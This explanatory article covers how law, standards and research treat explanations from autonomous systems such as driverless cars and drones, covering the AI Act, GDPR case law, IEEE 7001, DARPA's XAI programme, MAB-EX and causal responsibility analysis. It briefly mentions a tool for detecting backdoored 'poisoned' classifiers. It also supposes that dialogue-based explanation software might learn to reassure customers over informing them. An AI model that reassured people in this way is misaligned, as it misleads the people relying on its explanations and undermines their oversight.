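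The AI Act's requirements mostly do not apply to cars. Annex I of the Act divides regulated products into two groups. Products in Section A, such as medical devices, must comply with both the Act and their own safety law. Products in Section B, which covers road vehicles and civil aviation, including many drones, remain under their own laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that AI systems in Section B products are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. The laws for those sectors are to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, "in due course".

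The Omnibus also moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. A warehouse robot that counts as machinery is therefore now in much the same legal position as a car.

The same law postponed the high-risk rules for everyone else. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems, such as those that select job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Articles 13 and 14 will still not apply directly to cars after these dates.

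For now, oversight of a driverless car in the EU depends on the vehicle rules. The European Commission requires manufacturers to give occupants a way to request a safe stop. If the car's safety concept includes a remote operator, occupants must also be able to call the operator, who must have camera views of the cabin and the car's surroundings. The operator may not drive the car, but can request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while stationary.

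If a car keeps braking for shadows, the passenger can end the trip and the operator can see that the road is empty. But the regulation's provisions on human interaction don't require the car to show either of them what it has detected. Occupants must receive "adequate information" where safe operation requires it, which seems to mean warnings and instructions rather than reasons for the car's actions.

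### Giving reasons to the person affected

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to a general right to reasons. It covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

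The right under Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing but not driving a car. The list does include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, but Article 86 exempts that category. The planned changes to vehicle law will not by themselves extend the right to driving, because they concern Articles 8 to 15. Biometric identification is in Annex III, so if a police drone identified people by their faces, the officers' decision to stop someone because of a match could fall under Article 86, subject to exceptions in police law.

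The right's start date is less clear. The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a later chapter that was due to apply from August 2026. Even if that date still stands, people probably could not rely on the right before the definition takes effect in December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and gives people a right to some explanations. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached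 that rating.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. It might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

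The requirement to describe what was "actually applied" should rule out post hoc rationalisations. If the software relied on an applicant's address when refusing her, a plausible explanation based on her income would not meet the requirement.

The ruling could in principle apply to a driving decision, but only if three conditions are met. The car must have processed personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It must have made the decision without human involvement, and the decision must have had a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. A pedestrian whose leg was broken by a driverless car could argue that all three are met, because the car's cameras filmed her, no human chose its path, and the injury is significant.

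The GDPR's provision on automated decisions, however, concerns decisions about a person, such as whether to lend her money. A car that misjudges a pedestrian's speed doesn't evaluate her as an individual, and would have treated anyone else in the same place the same way. A court could read the provision more broadly, but this would go considerably beyond the credit case. The argument for applying it is weaker still for a driver who runs into a car that has braked for a shadow. The car may not have used any data about her when it braked, so there would be no use of her data to explain.

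The ruling applies much more naturally to decisions about the service than to the driving itself. If a robotaxi company's software automatically banned a customer because of her past behaviour, and the ban seriously affected her, she could ask which data led to it.

### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001-2021 is a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body. It covers all autonomous systems, from cars to care robots, and gives engineers a way to specify and measure how transparent a system is. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

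The standard distinguishes five groups of people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. For each group, it defines transparency levels from 0 (none) to 5. One car may have a high level for investigators, who need recorded data, and a low level for its passengers. The level each group needs depends on the system and the harm it could do, and the standard doesn't set one overall level that every system must reach.

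For users, the levels ask for progressively more.

| Level | What the user must receive | In the example of a car that brakes for a shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation on how the system works in general and how it behaves in typical situations | A guide which states that the car stops for people and may sometimes brake needlessly in low sun |
| 2 | Interactive training material in which she can rehearse using the system | A simulated ride in which the car brakes suddenly and she practises asking it to stop |
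| 3 | A brief, immediate answer to "why did you do that?" | "I braked because I detected a pedestrian in my lane." |
| 4 | A brief, immediate answer to "what would you do if...?" | "If someone stepped out at an unpainted crossing, I would brake." |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to her needs and the situation | More detail for a nervous first-time passenger than for a daily commuter |

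The manufacturer can reach the first two levels without changing the car's software. Level 3 requires the car to identify what caused a recent action. A modular car could look up the cause in its planner's log, but the makers of an end-to-end network would need another way to find it. The standard defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of the behaviour, so a made-up reason should not qualify. Even an honest answer, like the one in the table, would explain why the car braked without justifying the decision.

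Level 4 is harder because the log cannot contain an event that hasn't happened. The car has to construct the imagined scene and either run its own decision software on it or use a reliable model of that software. But the answers would be easier to check. If a passenger were told that the network that brakes for painted crossings would also brake at an unpainted one, engineers could test that prediction on a track and find it false.

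By this measure, the EU's vehicle rules require little. The manufacturer must write an operating manual, which would roughly meet level 1 for anyone who received it. But it must make the manual available only to the owner, the operating staff and the authorities, and not necessarily to each passenger. The rules' provisions on human interaction do not require a car to answer the questions at levels 3 and 4.

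### What a passenger or an injured pedestrian can demand

A passenger in a driverless vehicle approved under the EU rules can make it stop and, if the design includes a remote operator, call the operator. Under the GDPR, she can ask for a copy of the personal data the company holds about her, which may include cabin footage. But the company has no clear legal duty to tell her why the car braked if she asks.

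An injured pedestrian in the EU can likewise request video that shows her, although the company must be able to identify her in it and may have to protect other people's privacy. She should ask quickly, because the European Commission allows the recorder to overwrite its oldest data once the memory is full, subject to the applicable rules on access. Under the regulation, who may see the event record depends on other EU or national law.

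Since 2017, German road traffic law has given some claimants access to data from cars that can drive themselves but also hand control back to a driver. The keeper must release certain data to third parties, such as victims, who need them for a legal claim over an accident involving the car. These data show whether the driver or the system was in control, whether the system had asked the driver to take over, and whether it had a fault. They would help a victim decide whom to sue, but she could not learn from them why the system failed to stop.

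A new EU product liability directive goes further for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily understood form. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. This is the closest an injured pedestrian will come to having a right to an explanation, but she must bring a claim to use it.

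In the United States, someone who sues after a crash can usually obtain relevant records through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence. The federal reporting order does not give the person suing a separate right to the company's reasons. A victim in Britain may need an explanation less urgently, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a vehicle that legally counts as self-driving to compensate people for an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself. The victim must show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not why its software made the mistake.

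## How did explainable AI research turn the expectation into a requirement?

EU vehicle law requires driverless cars to record the "reason for the occurrence" of an event, but does not define what counts as a reason. Computer scientists met the same problem decades earlier in medical software. They first asked what a program would have to store to answer "why?", and later how an engineer could specify a good answer and test for it.

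### Rules without their reasons

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Several medical expert systems of the 1970s could answer questions by displaying the rules they had used. One of them, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, developed at MIT, recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is hard to prescribe because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one.

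The Advisor produced its explanations by translating its code into English. If a doctor asked how it adjusted for calcium, it printed that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when the level in the patient's blood exceeded 10. The doctor could check that the program had followed its rule, but could not find out why calcium should affect the dose.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) traces this gap to how people write programs. You can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does, and a program can apply a medical rule without containing the medical reason for it. Here the reason is that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to fall into a dangerous rhythm. The programmers needed that fact to write the rule, but the program could run without it, so the code did not include it.

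Swartout's solution was to have another program write the Advisor and keep a record of how it did so. This automatic programmer drew on two stores of knowledge. The "domain model" held facts, such as which conditions cause which changes in the heart. The "domain principles" held general methods for treating patients. It worked as follows:

1. It started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke this into smaller goals, including "anticipate toxicity".
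2. It looked for a principle that served the smaller goal. One principle was that if some finding in a patient and a drug can together cause a dangerous change, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.
3. It searched the domain model for findings that fitted this pattern, and found high calcium and low potassium.
4. It wrote a specific rule for each finding, then broke those rules down further until it reached basic operations such as multiplication.
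5. It stored every step in a tree that linked each piece of code to the goal and the facts it came from.

When a doctor asked why the new Advisor needed the potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the relevant branch of the tree. Its explanation was that low potassium and digitalis have the same effect on the heart, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low. If the doctor then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter explanation that included the analogy with potassium.

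This justifies the rule by deriving it from medical facts and the aim of not poisoning the patient. But when a calculation needed numerical weights, the developer supplied them, so the tree contained no medical reason for those numbers. The doctor also typed in the test results. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, XPLAIN would have used a sound rule to justify the wrong dose, just as a car with a sound rule about pedestrians can brake wrongly if it mistakes a shadow for a person.

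Swartout's method also depends on a person or program deriving the rules step by step. Training a neural network instead adjusts the network's weights to fit examples, and a complete record of those adjustments would contain no principle that a doctor or a traffic lawyer could assess.

### DARPA's programme

By the mid-2010s, neural networks had become the most accurate method for many tasks, and the US military wanted to use them. But machines that perceive, learn and act on their own would be less effective if they could not explain their actions to the people using them, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) therefore ran a research programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* describes its goal as systems that users could understand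 and "appropriately trust", so an explanation that persuaded people to trust a bad system would count as a failure.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update from November 2017, the programme's manager David Gunning listed what a user should be able to find out: why the system took an action, why it didn't choose an alternative, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. Most of these questions concern the system's general behaviour, so explaining a single decision cannot answer them.

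DARPA set the teams problems in two areas. In data analysis, a system picked out events of interest from images, video and other data, and had to explain its recommendations to an analyst. In autonomy, a system learned to act in simulated missions and had to explain its actions to an operator. The autonomy problem is harder in one respect, because an operator may have to judge an action whose purpose only becomes clear several moves later, while an analyst can compare a label with the picture in front of her.

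Turek, then the programme's manager, groups the teams' methods into three strategies in his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. One was to build models with an interpretable structure. Another was to modify deep networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or generated explanations alongside their outputs. The third was to treat a finished model as a closed box, experiment on it, and infer a simpler model that behaved roughly the same way.

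Some of the tools improved the systems they were meant to explain. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, developed guided zoom, which checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and corrects the classification if not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an interactive tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail whenever a hidden trigger appears. A person using it did better than the automatic detectors of the time.

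Berkeley researchers also worked on self-driving cars. They let people give a driving model advice as written rules, which the model used to change its behaviour. Turek reports that this made the car safer and increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. That seems reasonable, since a passenger who learns that her car brakes too late near schools would presumably want to correct the fault, and an explanation alone doesn't let her do that.

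The programme tested explanations on people as well as on benchmarks. About 12,700 people took part in its studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example on a crowdsourcing website, and 1,900 under a researcher's guidance. In one study, radiologists used a tool from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare that explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing similar X-rays from the training data. The radiologists predicted the algorithm's output better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. The examples had evidently taught them how the algorithm behaved, though this did not establish whether its diagnosis was right.

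Turek's conclusions from the user studies are more qualified than the programme's aims:

- Users prefer a system that gives explanations with its decisions to one that gives only decisions.
- Explanations improve people's performance only when the task is hard enough for them to need help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
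- The measured effects can change over time.

The finding about errors supports the argument that supervisors need explanations, because a supervisor's job is to catch errors. The finding about mental effort counts against giving a test driver anything longer than a few words. The preference for explanations shows little by itself, since people might like a fluent rationalisation just as much. Experimenters can check for this by giving some participants a "placebo", an explanation with no real content. However, *Position*, a 2025 review of 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, found that most of the studies did not compare explanations with a baseline or with placebos.

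### A requirement that can fail a test

DARPA's researchers could report that an explanation helped under certain conditions. A manufacturer needs something more definite, because it has to decide whether the explanation feature is finished. Software engineers decide this by writing requirements. Functional requirements specify what a system must do, such as deliver a parcel, while non-functional requirements specify qualities it must have while doing it, such as security or speed.

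"The drone shall be explainable" is too vague to be a useful requirement because no test could show that the drone had failed it. Researchers ran into this vagueness in January 2019 at a seminar on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), the report on the seminar, records a working group's complaint that different researchers used "explainability" in different senses. The group concluded that a system can be explainable only in certain respects and to certain people.

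*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) develops this idea with the example of a satnav that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because of a traffic message about an accident. The raw message log would explain the detour to an engineer, but an ordinary driver would need the same information in another form, such as an accident symbol on the map. If there had been no accident, the symbol would misrepresent the situation, and Bohlender and Köhl would not count it as an explanation. They also require real understanding rather than the feeling of having understood.

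Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, then proposed a definition with the long-term aim of certifying systems as explainable. It has two parts:

- For a target group $G$ in a context $C$, $E$ explains aspect $Y$ of $X$ if any representative member of $G$ who processes $E$ there comes to understand that aspect.
- A system is explainable in that respect if some means $M$ can produce such an $E$ in context $C$.

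$X$ is the thing to be explained, and $M$ may be the system itself, another program or a human expert. The "representative member" has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group being addressed, so a map can still be a useful explanation even if one customer cannot read it.

An engineer can fill in these variables for a drone that turns back before delivering a parcel:

> When the drone abandons a delivery, the customer's app shall display a message within ten seconds. The message shall enable a customer waiting outdoors with no drone training to tell which condition made the drone turn back.

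$X$ is the abandoned delivery, $Y$ the condition that triggered it, $G$ untrained customers, $C$ the wait outdoors and $M$ the app. To test whether people understand the app's messages, the company could show correct messages to 60 such customers on a phone outdoors, and require at least 54 to pick the actual cause from a list of four. If only 80% of all customers could understand the messages, the app would still have about a 3% chance of passing. If the company found this too risky, it could test more people.

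A message that always gave wind as the cause would be clear but often false. So the company should also simulate 1,000 abandoned flights with known causes, such as strong wind, a low battery, a person on the landing spot or closed airspace, and require the app to name the right cause in at least 990. This is a requirement because the drone can now fail it. All these numbers are invented, and a real company would have to defend its choice.

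The requirement still covers only explanation. A customer may know that wind made the drone turn back but wonder whether a light breeze was a good enough reason. To cover justification, the engineer would have to change $Y$ to include the wind limit, the measured speed and the reason for that limit.

Good explainability requirements remain difficult to write because they describe communication with people but must also be verifiable. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) offers a step-by-step workflow for writing them. Engineers must also decide which events need an explanation. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) classifies situations likely to confuse smart-home users. In one, a household robot ignores repeated orders to hang the washing on the balcony. The robot is working properly, but its owner doesn't know that it has access to a forecast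 of rain. Sadeghi and colleagues expect the need for an explanation to grow when the behaviour is complex, costly or rare, so a drone's first abandoned delivery would need a message more than its daily return to base.

### Nine supporting requirements

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026) compares the definition by Köhl and colleagues with three later ones and lists nine requirements that support explainability. The drone example shows what each requirement would involve.

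| Requirement | What it demands | For the drone that turns back |
|---|---|---|
| Producibility | Some means of producing explanations | The app can obtain the cause from the flight software. |
| Understandability | The information adds to the addressee's understanding | Customers can tell why the parcel has not arrived. |
| Presentation | A form the addressee can take in | The message is short and readable in sunlight. |
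| Content | Meaning the addressee can interpret | It refers to "strong wind" instead of an error code. |
| Correctness | Derivation from provably correct models of the system and its context | The stated cause follows from the flight software's actual rules. |
| Goodness | Correctness plus a measurable gain in understanding | The app passes both the simulation and the customer test. |
| Timing | Delivery before, during or after the event, as needed | A warning appears before take-off if wind is likely. |
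| Scope | Information about one event or general behaviour | The customer can also look up when drones turn back. |
| Modelability | Models of the user, system, context and explanation | The software represents wind limits and what customers know. |

Leue and colleagues check the list against two imagined scenarios in which software manages traffic at a city junction. In one, Alice is riding to work in an autonomous car. Before she notices any problem, the traffic software notifies her of roadworks on her usual route and the car switches to a faster one. In the other, Bob is driving an emergency vehicle to the hospital and cannot see what is happening at the junction ahead. He asks how to get through, and the software sends a route and live pictures of the junction to his navigation display so he can check the route himself.

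Alice needs a brief, unprompted message, while Bob needs an immediate answer he can rely on with other people's lives at stake. His case leads Leue and colleagues to include correctness in their definition of an explanation, which covers only "provably correct" information that measurably helps someone understand. The live pictures are arguably the best part of the example because they give Bob evidence for the route without requiring him to trust the software's model of the junction.

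The scenarios illustrate the list but don't test it, since nobody built the traffic software or measured anyone's understanding. The correctness requirement is also weaker than it looks. Leue and colleagues concede that models of a system's surroundings can't be completely correct, because they always simplify. Suppose engineers had proved that a car's planner brakes for every pedestrian on its object list. The explanation "I braked for a pedestrian" would follow from that proof and the list, even if the car had mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. For an end-to-end driving network, engineers usually wouldn't even have a proved model of the planner.

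### The MAB-EX loop

Besides a requirement for what an explanation must achieve, engineers need a design that can achieve it. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes one called MAB-EX, for monitor, analyse, build and explain. It adapts IBM's control loop for software that adjusts itself while running. Engineers can add MAB-EX to an existing system as a separate layer.

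Their example is a driver-assistance system for a road narrowed by roadworks. Approaching cars register by radio with a controller, which tells each driver to pass or stop. The controller tells one driver to stop although the roadworks are in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks clear.

1. **Monitor.** The explanation layer collects data from sensors, commands from the controller and possibly the user's reactions. Here it records which lane the car is in and the controller's refusal to let it enter.
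2. **Analyse.** The layer looks for a need to explain. The driver may ask a question, or the system may behave in a way that is unusual or likely to confuse her. A refusal to a car in the apparently clear lane is such a case.
3. **Build.** The layer compares the recorded events with an "explanation model", which links the system's actions to their possible causes. It finds that cars are coming through from the other side and that an emergency vehicle has registered to pass.
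4. **Explain.** The layer puts this result into a form suited to the recipient, using a model of what she knows and prefers. The driver gets a sentence on her display, while an engineer might get the sequence of radio messages.

If an event occurs that the explanation model doesn't cover, a learning component can update the model, perhaps with help from human experts. The explanation may then come too late for the first driver but in time for the next one.

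Most of the difficulty is in the build step, for which Blumreiter and colleagues describe two kinds of model. The simpler is a tree that an expert draws by hand. Its root is "vehicle stops", its branches are possible causes, and each branch has a condition to check and a sentence to display. Researchers had already used such trees to explain autonomous underwater vehicles to their operators. But a tree covers only the causes its designer thought of. And, as Swartout noticed with prepared text, programmers can change the software and forget to change the explanation, which may then describe a rule that no longer exists.

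The alternative is a set of executable scenarios, short formal rules about which messages must, may or must not follow which events. Each rule has a comment giving its reason. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the layer searches back through earlier states to the moment when an ambulance joined the queue. It could also run the rules forward to estimate when she may go. If engineers also use these scenarios as the controller's code, the explanation cannot diverge from the controller's behaviour in this way, although the comments still can.

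Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, suggest extracting the explanation model from a formal model that engineers have already used to prove the system safe. In their example, a car may enter a junction only if its path is clear and it has the highest priority. A car's priority rises as it waits. Each condition for an action in the formal model becomes a reason in the explanation model. Engineers then hide details that a given audience doesn't need.

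The formal model may record that a car brakes because variable $b$ must not exceed a constant $c$, but not that $c$ comes from a traffic rule. Schwammberger and Klös would have an expert supply this information, or take it from a formalised rule book, though they do not implement the process. A justification needs this kind of knowledge, which the old Digitalis Advisor also lacked. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews several later extensions of MAB-EX, including one that produces explanations using a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real system.

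### Delivering an explanation or building one together

In its basic form, MAB-EX sends information one way. Blumreiter and colleagues note that the process stops being a loop once the recipient has her explanation, unless she asks a follow-up question or the system monitors her reaction. Köhl and colleagues' definition likewise describes a person who processes an explanation and then understands.

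The German research centre TRR 318, run by the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, starts instead from the view that the explainer and the listener build an explanation together. In *Explanation as a social practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers too often treat an explanation as complete once it accurately describes a system's internals, and treat its recipient as passive. When people explain things to each other, the listener frowns, asks or rephrases, and the speaker adjusts. The two may also work out along the way what needs explaining. Rohlfing and colleagues call this "co-construction". It relies on monitoring how much the listener has understood and on scaffolding, which is temporary help suited to that level.

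Suppose the drone's customer reads that strong wind prevented the delivery and replies that the air in her garden is still. A system built for one-way explanation could only repeat the message in simpler words. One built for dialogue could recognise that she understands the message but doubts the reason, and answer that the drone measured gusts above its limit at a height of 40 metres. She is now asking for a justification instead of an explanation, and the engineers could not have predicted this from the target group she belongs to.

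Dialogue is harder to test because conversations vary. The company could still specify an outcome, such as nine in ten customers identifying the cause after at most two follow-up questions. It would also have to keep the simulation test, because software that adapts its answers until the customer seems satisfied might learn to reassure her instead of informing her. Dialogue also takes time, so it is practical for a customer waiting for a parcel but not for a test driver in an emergency.

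## What does perspicuous computing ask of a system?

MAB-EX adds an explanation layer to a system that engineers have already built. Researchers on perspicuous computing want engineers to design a machine from the start so that it can account for its own behaviour. They try to derive those accounts mathematically from a model of the machine instead of composing a plausible description afterwards.

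### The Center for Perspicuous Computing

Saarland University and TU Dresden set up the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC) in January 2019, together with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Its official name is Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 248 (TRR 248). It has about 80 researchers, including 50 PhD students, and brings together computer scientists, psychologists and legal scholars. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds the centre in four-year periods, and the second ends at the close of 2026. TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026), a news item from 26 November, reports that the DFG has granted about €13 million for a third period.

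CPEC argues that people are losing the ability to understand and control software while software takes part in more of the decisions that affect them. It attributes this to how engineers build computer systems, which "do not have any built-in concepts to explicate their behaviour". Such a system computes a result and passes it on without any indication of how the result arose or whether it is plausible.

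The car brakes for a shadow because its perception module gives the planner an entry for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. The entry contains a label and a position, but not the fact that the lidar showed a clear road. A perspicuous car would keep that fact and provide it when somebody needed it.

CPEC calls what such a car produces an explication, an account of a system's behaviour that comes from the system itself or from an analysis tool. It may be a proof, a sequence of states or a table of numbers, and most passengers could not use it. DFG's *TRR 248*, the funder's public record of the project, describes turning explications into explanations that people can understand as a separate task for researchers on visualisation, language and interfaces.

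The centre wants systems to be perspicuous at three moments. At design time, an engineer should be able to find out that a single camera error can stop the car. At run time, a remote assistant should be able to see that only the camera supports the detection. At inspection time, after a collision or a fault, an investigator should be able to work out which components caused it.

The centre has three project groups. Analyse & Explicate develops methods for finding causes and effects in a system's behaviour. Construct works on programming languages and components that make the behaviour easier to understand from the start. Explain & Interact studies the people involved, with projects on safely handing control of a vehicle to a human and on informing operators in drone control centres. According to the DFG, the centre has gradually taken on more psychology and law, and more work on applying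 the lessons of inspection to design.

### From a counterexample to a cause

CPEC's analysis methods grew out of formal verification, in which engineers check a system mathematically. They first describe the system as a transition system, a finite set of states with arrows showing which state can follow which. They also write a specification, such as "the car never brakes hard in an empty lane". A program called a model checker then checks every run the transition system allows. If no run breaks the specification, the program can produce a certificate, a proof that other software can check. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the specification.

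A counterexample shows an engineer that a system can fail, but *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) argues that she does not yet understand why it fails. The counterexample may be a very long run, and most of its steps may be irrelevant to the failure. For example, a run that ends in needless braking might also contain a lane change and a passenger opening a window.

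Causal analysis looks for the steps that mattered. It relies on the counterfactual principle that, without the cause, the effect would not have happened. The best-known mathematical version comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who describe a system as a set of variables linked by equations. On their definition, certain variables having the values they did caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

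- The variables did have those values, and the outcome did occur.
- If somebody had forced the variables to take certain other values and left everything else to follow its equations, the outcome would not have occurred.
- No smaller set of the variables meets the first two conditions.

The second condition has several more complicated versions for difficult cases. A survey by Baier and colleagues describes how researchers have applied the definition to counterexamples. A program flips true-or-false entries in the failed run, such as "person in lane". An entry is a cause if flipping it makes the run obey the specification, either alone or combined with other flips that were not enough by themselves.

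Flipping entries can produce a run that the system could never follow. Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, avoid this by comparing the failed run only with other runs of the same model. Let $\pi$ be the run that happened, $C$ the set of states that an engineer suspects as the cause, and $E$ the set of states in which the bad outcome has occurred. The run $\pi$ passes through $C$ and ends in $E$. A distance $d(\pi, \zeta)$ measures how much another run $\zeta$ differs from it. The first step is to find how close a run can come to $\pi$ while avoiding $C$:

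$$d_{\min} = \min\{\, d(\pi, \zeta) : \zeta \text{ avoids } C \,\}.$$

$C$ is a counterfactual cause of $E$ on $\pi$ if at least one run avoids $C$, and every such run at distance $d_{\min}$ also avoids $E$. The engineer makes the smallest changes that remove the suspected cause and checks whether the outcome disappears in every resulting run. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed this way of reading "if that had not happened", with possible worlds in place of runs.

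Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and brakes hard if either reports something in its lane. The lane is empty and the radar correctly reports that it is clear, but the camera reports a person, so the car brakes. If each sensor can be right or wrong, the model has four runs, and a run's distance from the actual run can be the number of sensor reports that differ between them.

| Camera | Radar | Car | Distance from what happened |
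|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Clear | Brakes | 0 (the actual run) |
| Person | Obstacle | Brakes | 1 |
| Clear | Clear | Drives on | 1 |
| Clear | Obstacle | Brakes | 2 |

To test whether the camera's false report caused the braking, the engineer discards the two runs that contain it. In the closest remaining run, both sensors report a clear lane and the car drives on. The false report is therefore a cause, even though the car can also brake needlessly without it, as in the last row.

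A computer can perform this test without listing every run. It deletes the suspected states and gives each remaining state a weight of 1 if its label differs from the label at the same step of the actual run, and 0 otherwise. Then it finds the lowest total weight of any route to braking (here 2) and of any route to driving on (here 1). If the total for driving on is lower, the suspected states are a cause. Parreaux and colleagues prove that, for this distance and two others, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

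However, the result depends on the choice of distance. Another of their distances treats runs as closer the longer they agree from the start. If the camera reports first, both runs without its error depart from the actual run at the same point, so they tie as the closest. In one of them the car still brakes, so by this measure the camera's error did not cause the braking.

Counting differing reports seems more sensible here, because a camera error gives no reason to suppose that the radar would have behaved differently. But this is a judgment about cars that cannot be derived from the mathematics. Parreaux and colleagues leave it to future experiments to establish which distances give desirable results in which situations.

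The four-run model also treats a false radar echo as possible without saying how likely it is. For random errors, researchers use the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect:

$$\Pr(E \mid C) > \Pr(E \mid \neg C).$$

Suppose a car makes 1,000 trips, 100 of them in low sun. It brakes needlessly on 5 of the low-sun trips and on 9 of the other 900, so low sun raises the probability of needless braking from 1% to 5%. But the inequality also holds in reverse, because low sun is present on 36% of the trips with needless braking and on only about 10% of the rest, even though braking cannot cause low sun. Definitions of this type therefore add the condition that the cause must come first. Even then, something else could explain the pattern, such as heavier traffic at sunset.

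### Dividing responsibility among components

Several components could often have prevented the same accident. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at night. The camera-based detector missed her, the radar software discarded her echo as clutter, and the planner was set to ignore anything only the radar reported. The car would have stopped if the detector had worked, or if the radar had reported her and the planner had been set to act on radar reports without confirmation from the camera.

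CPEC researchers measure each component's share with the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of joint work. They hold every choice in the recorded run fixed except those of one group of components. The group scores 1 if it could then have guaranteed a safe outcome, and 0 if not. In this example, the detector scores 1 alone. The radar and the planner each score 0 alone, but 1 together.

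The next step is to imagine correcting the components one at a time and note which correction first prevents the crash. Three components can be corrected in six orders.

| Order of correction | Correction that prevents the crash |
|---|---|
| Detector, radar, planner | Detector |
| Detector, planner, radar | Detector |
| Radar, detector, planner | Detector |
| Radar, planner, detector | Planner |
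| Planner, detector, radar | Detector |
| Planner, radar, detector | Radar |

The detector makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its responsibility value is 4/6, or 2/3. The radar and the planner get 1/6 each. For $n$ components, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{Sh}(a) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \bigl( v(B_\sigma(a) \cup \{a\}) - v(B_\sigma(a)) \bigr),$$

where the sum runs over all orders $\sigma$, $B_\sigma(a)$ is the group that comes before component $a$ in that order, and $v$ is the group's score. If the components could have prevented the accident between them, the values always add up to 1.

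*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) gives the same split in an example about a broken window. Rebeca fits ordinary glass when she could have fitted rock-proof glass, and Ada throws a rock through it. Julia could have thrown one too, but didn't. Rebeca gets 2/3 of the responsibility, and Ada and Julia get 1/6 each.

Julia's share comes from a pessimistic assumption that anyone whose choices are not part of the recorded run would have done the worst possible thing. Under this assumption, Julia would have thrown if Ada had held back. An engineer looking for weak points may want this assumption because it reveals a second way the same failure could happen, but a court would reject it.

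An optimistic version assumes that everything off the recorded run would have behaved well. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) shows that only states on the run can then have any responsibility. But for safety rules such as "never hit a pedestrian", all the responsible states receive the same value, so the engineer can't rank them.

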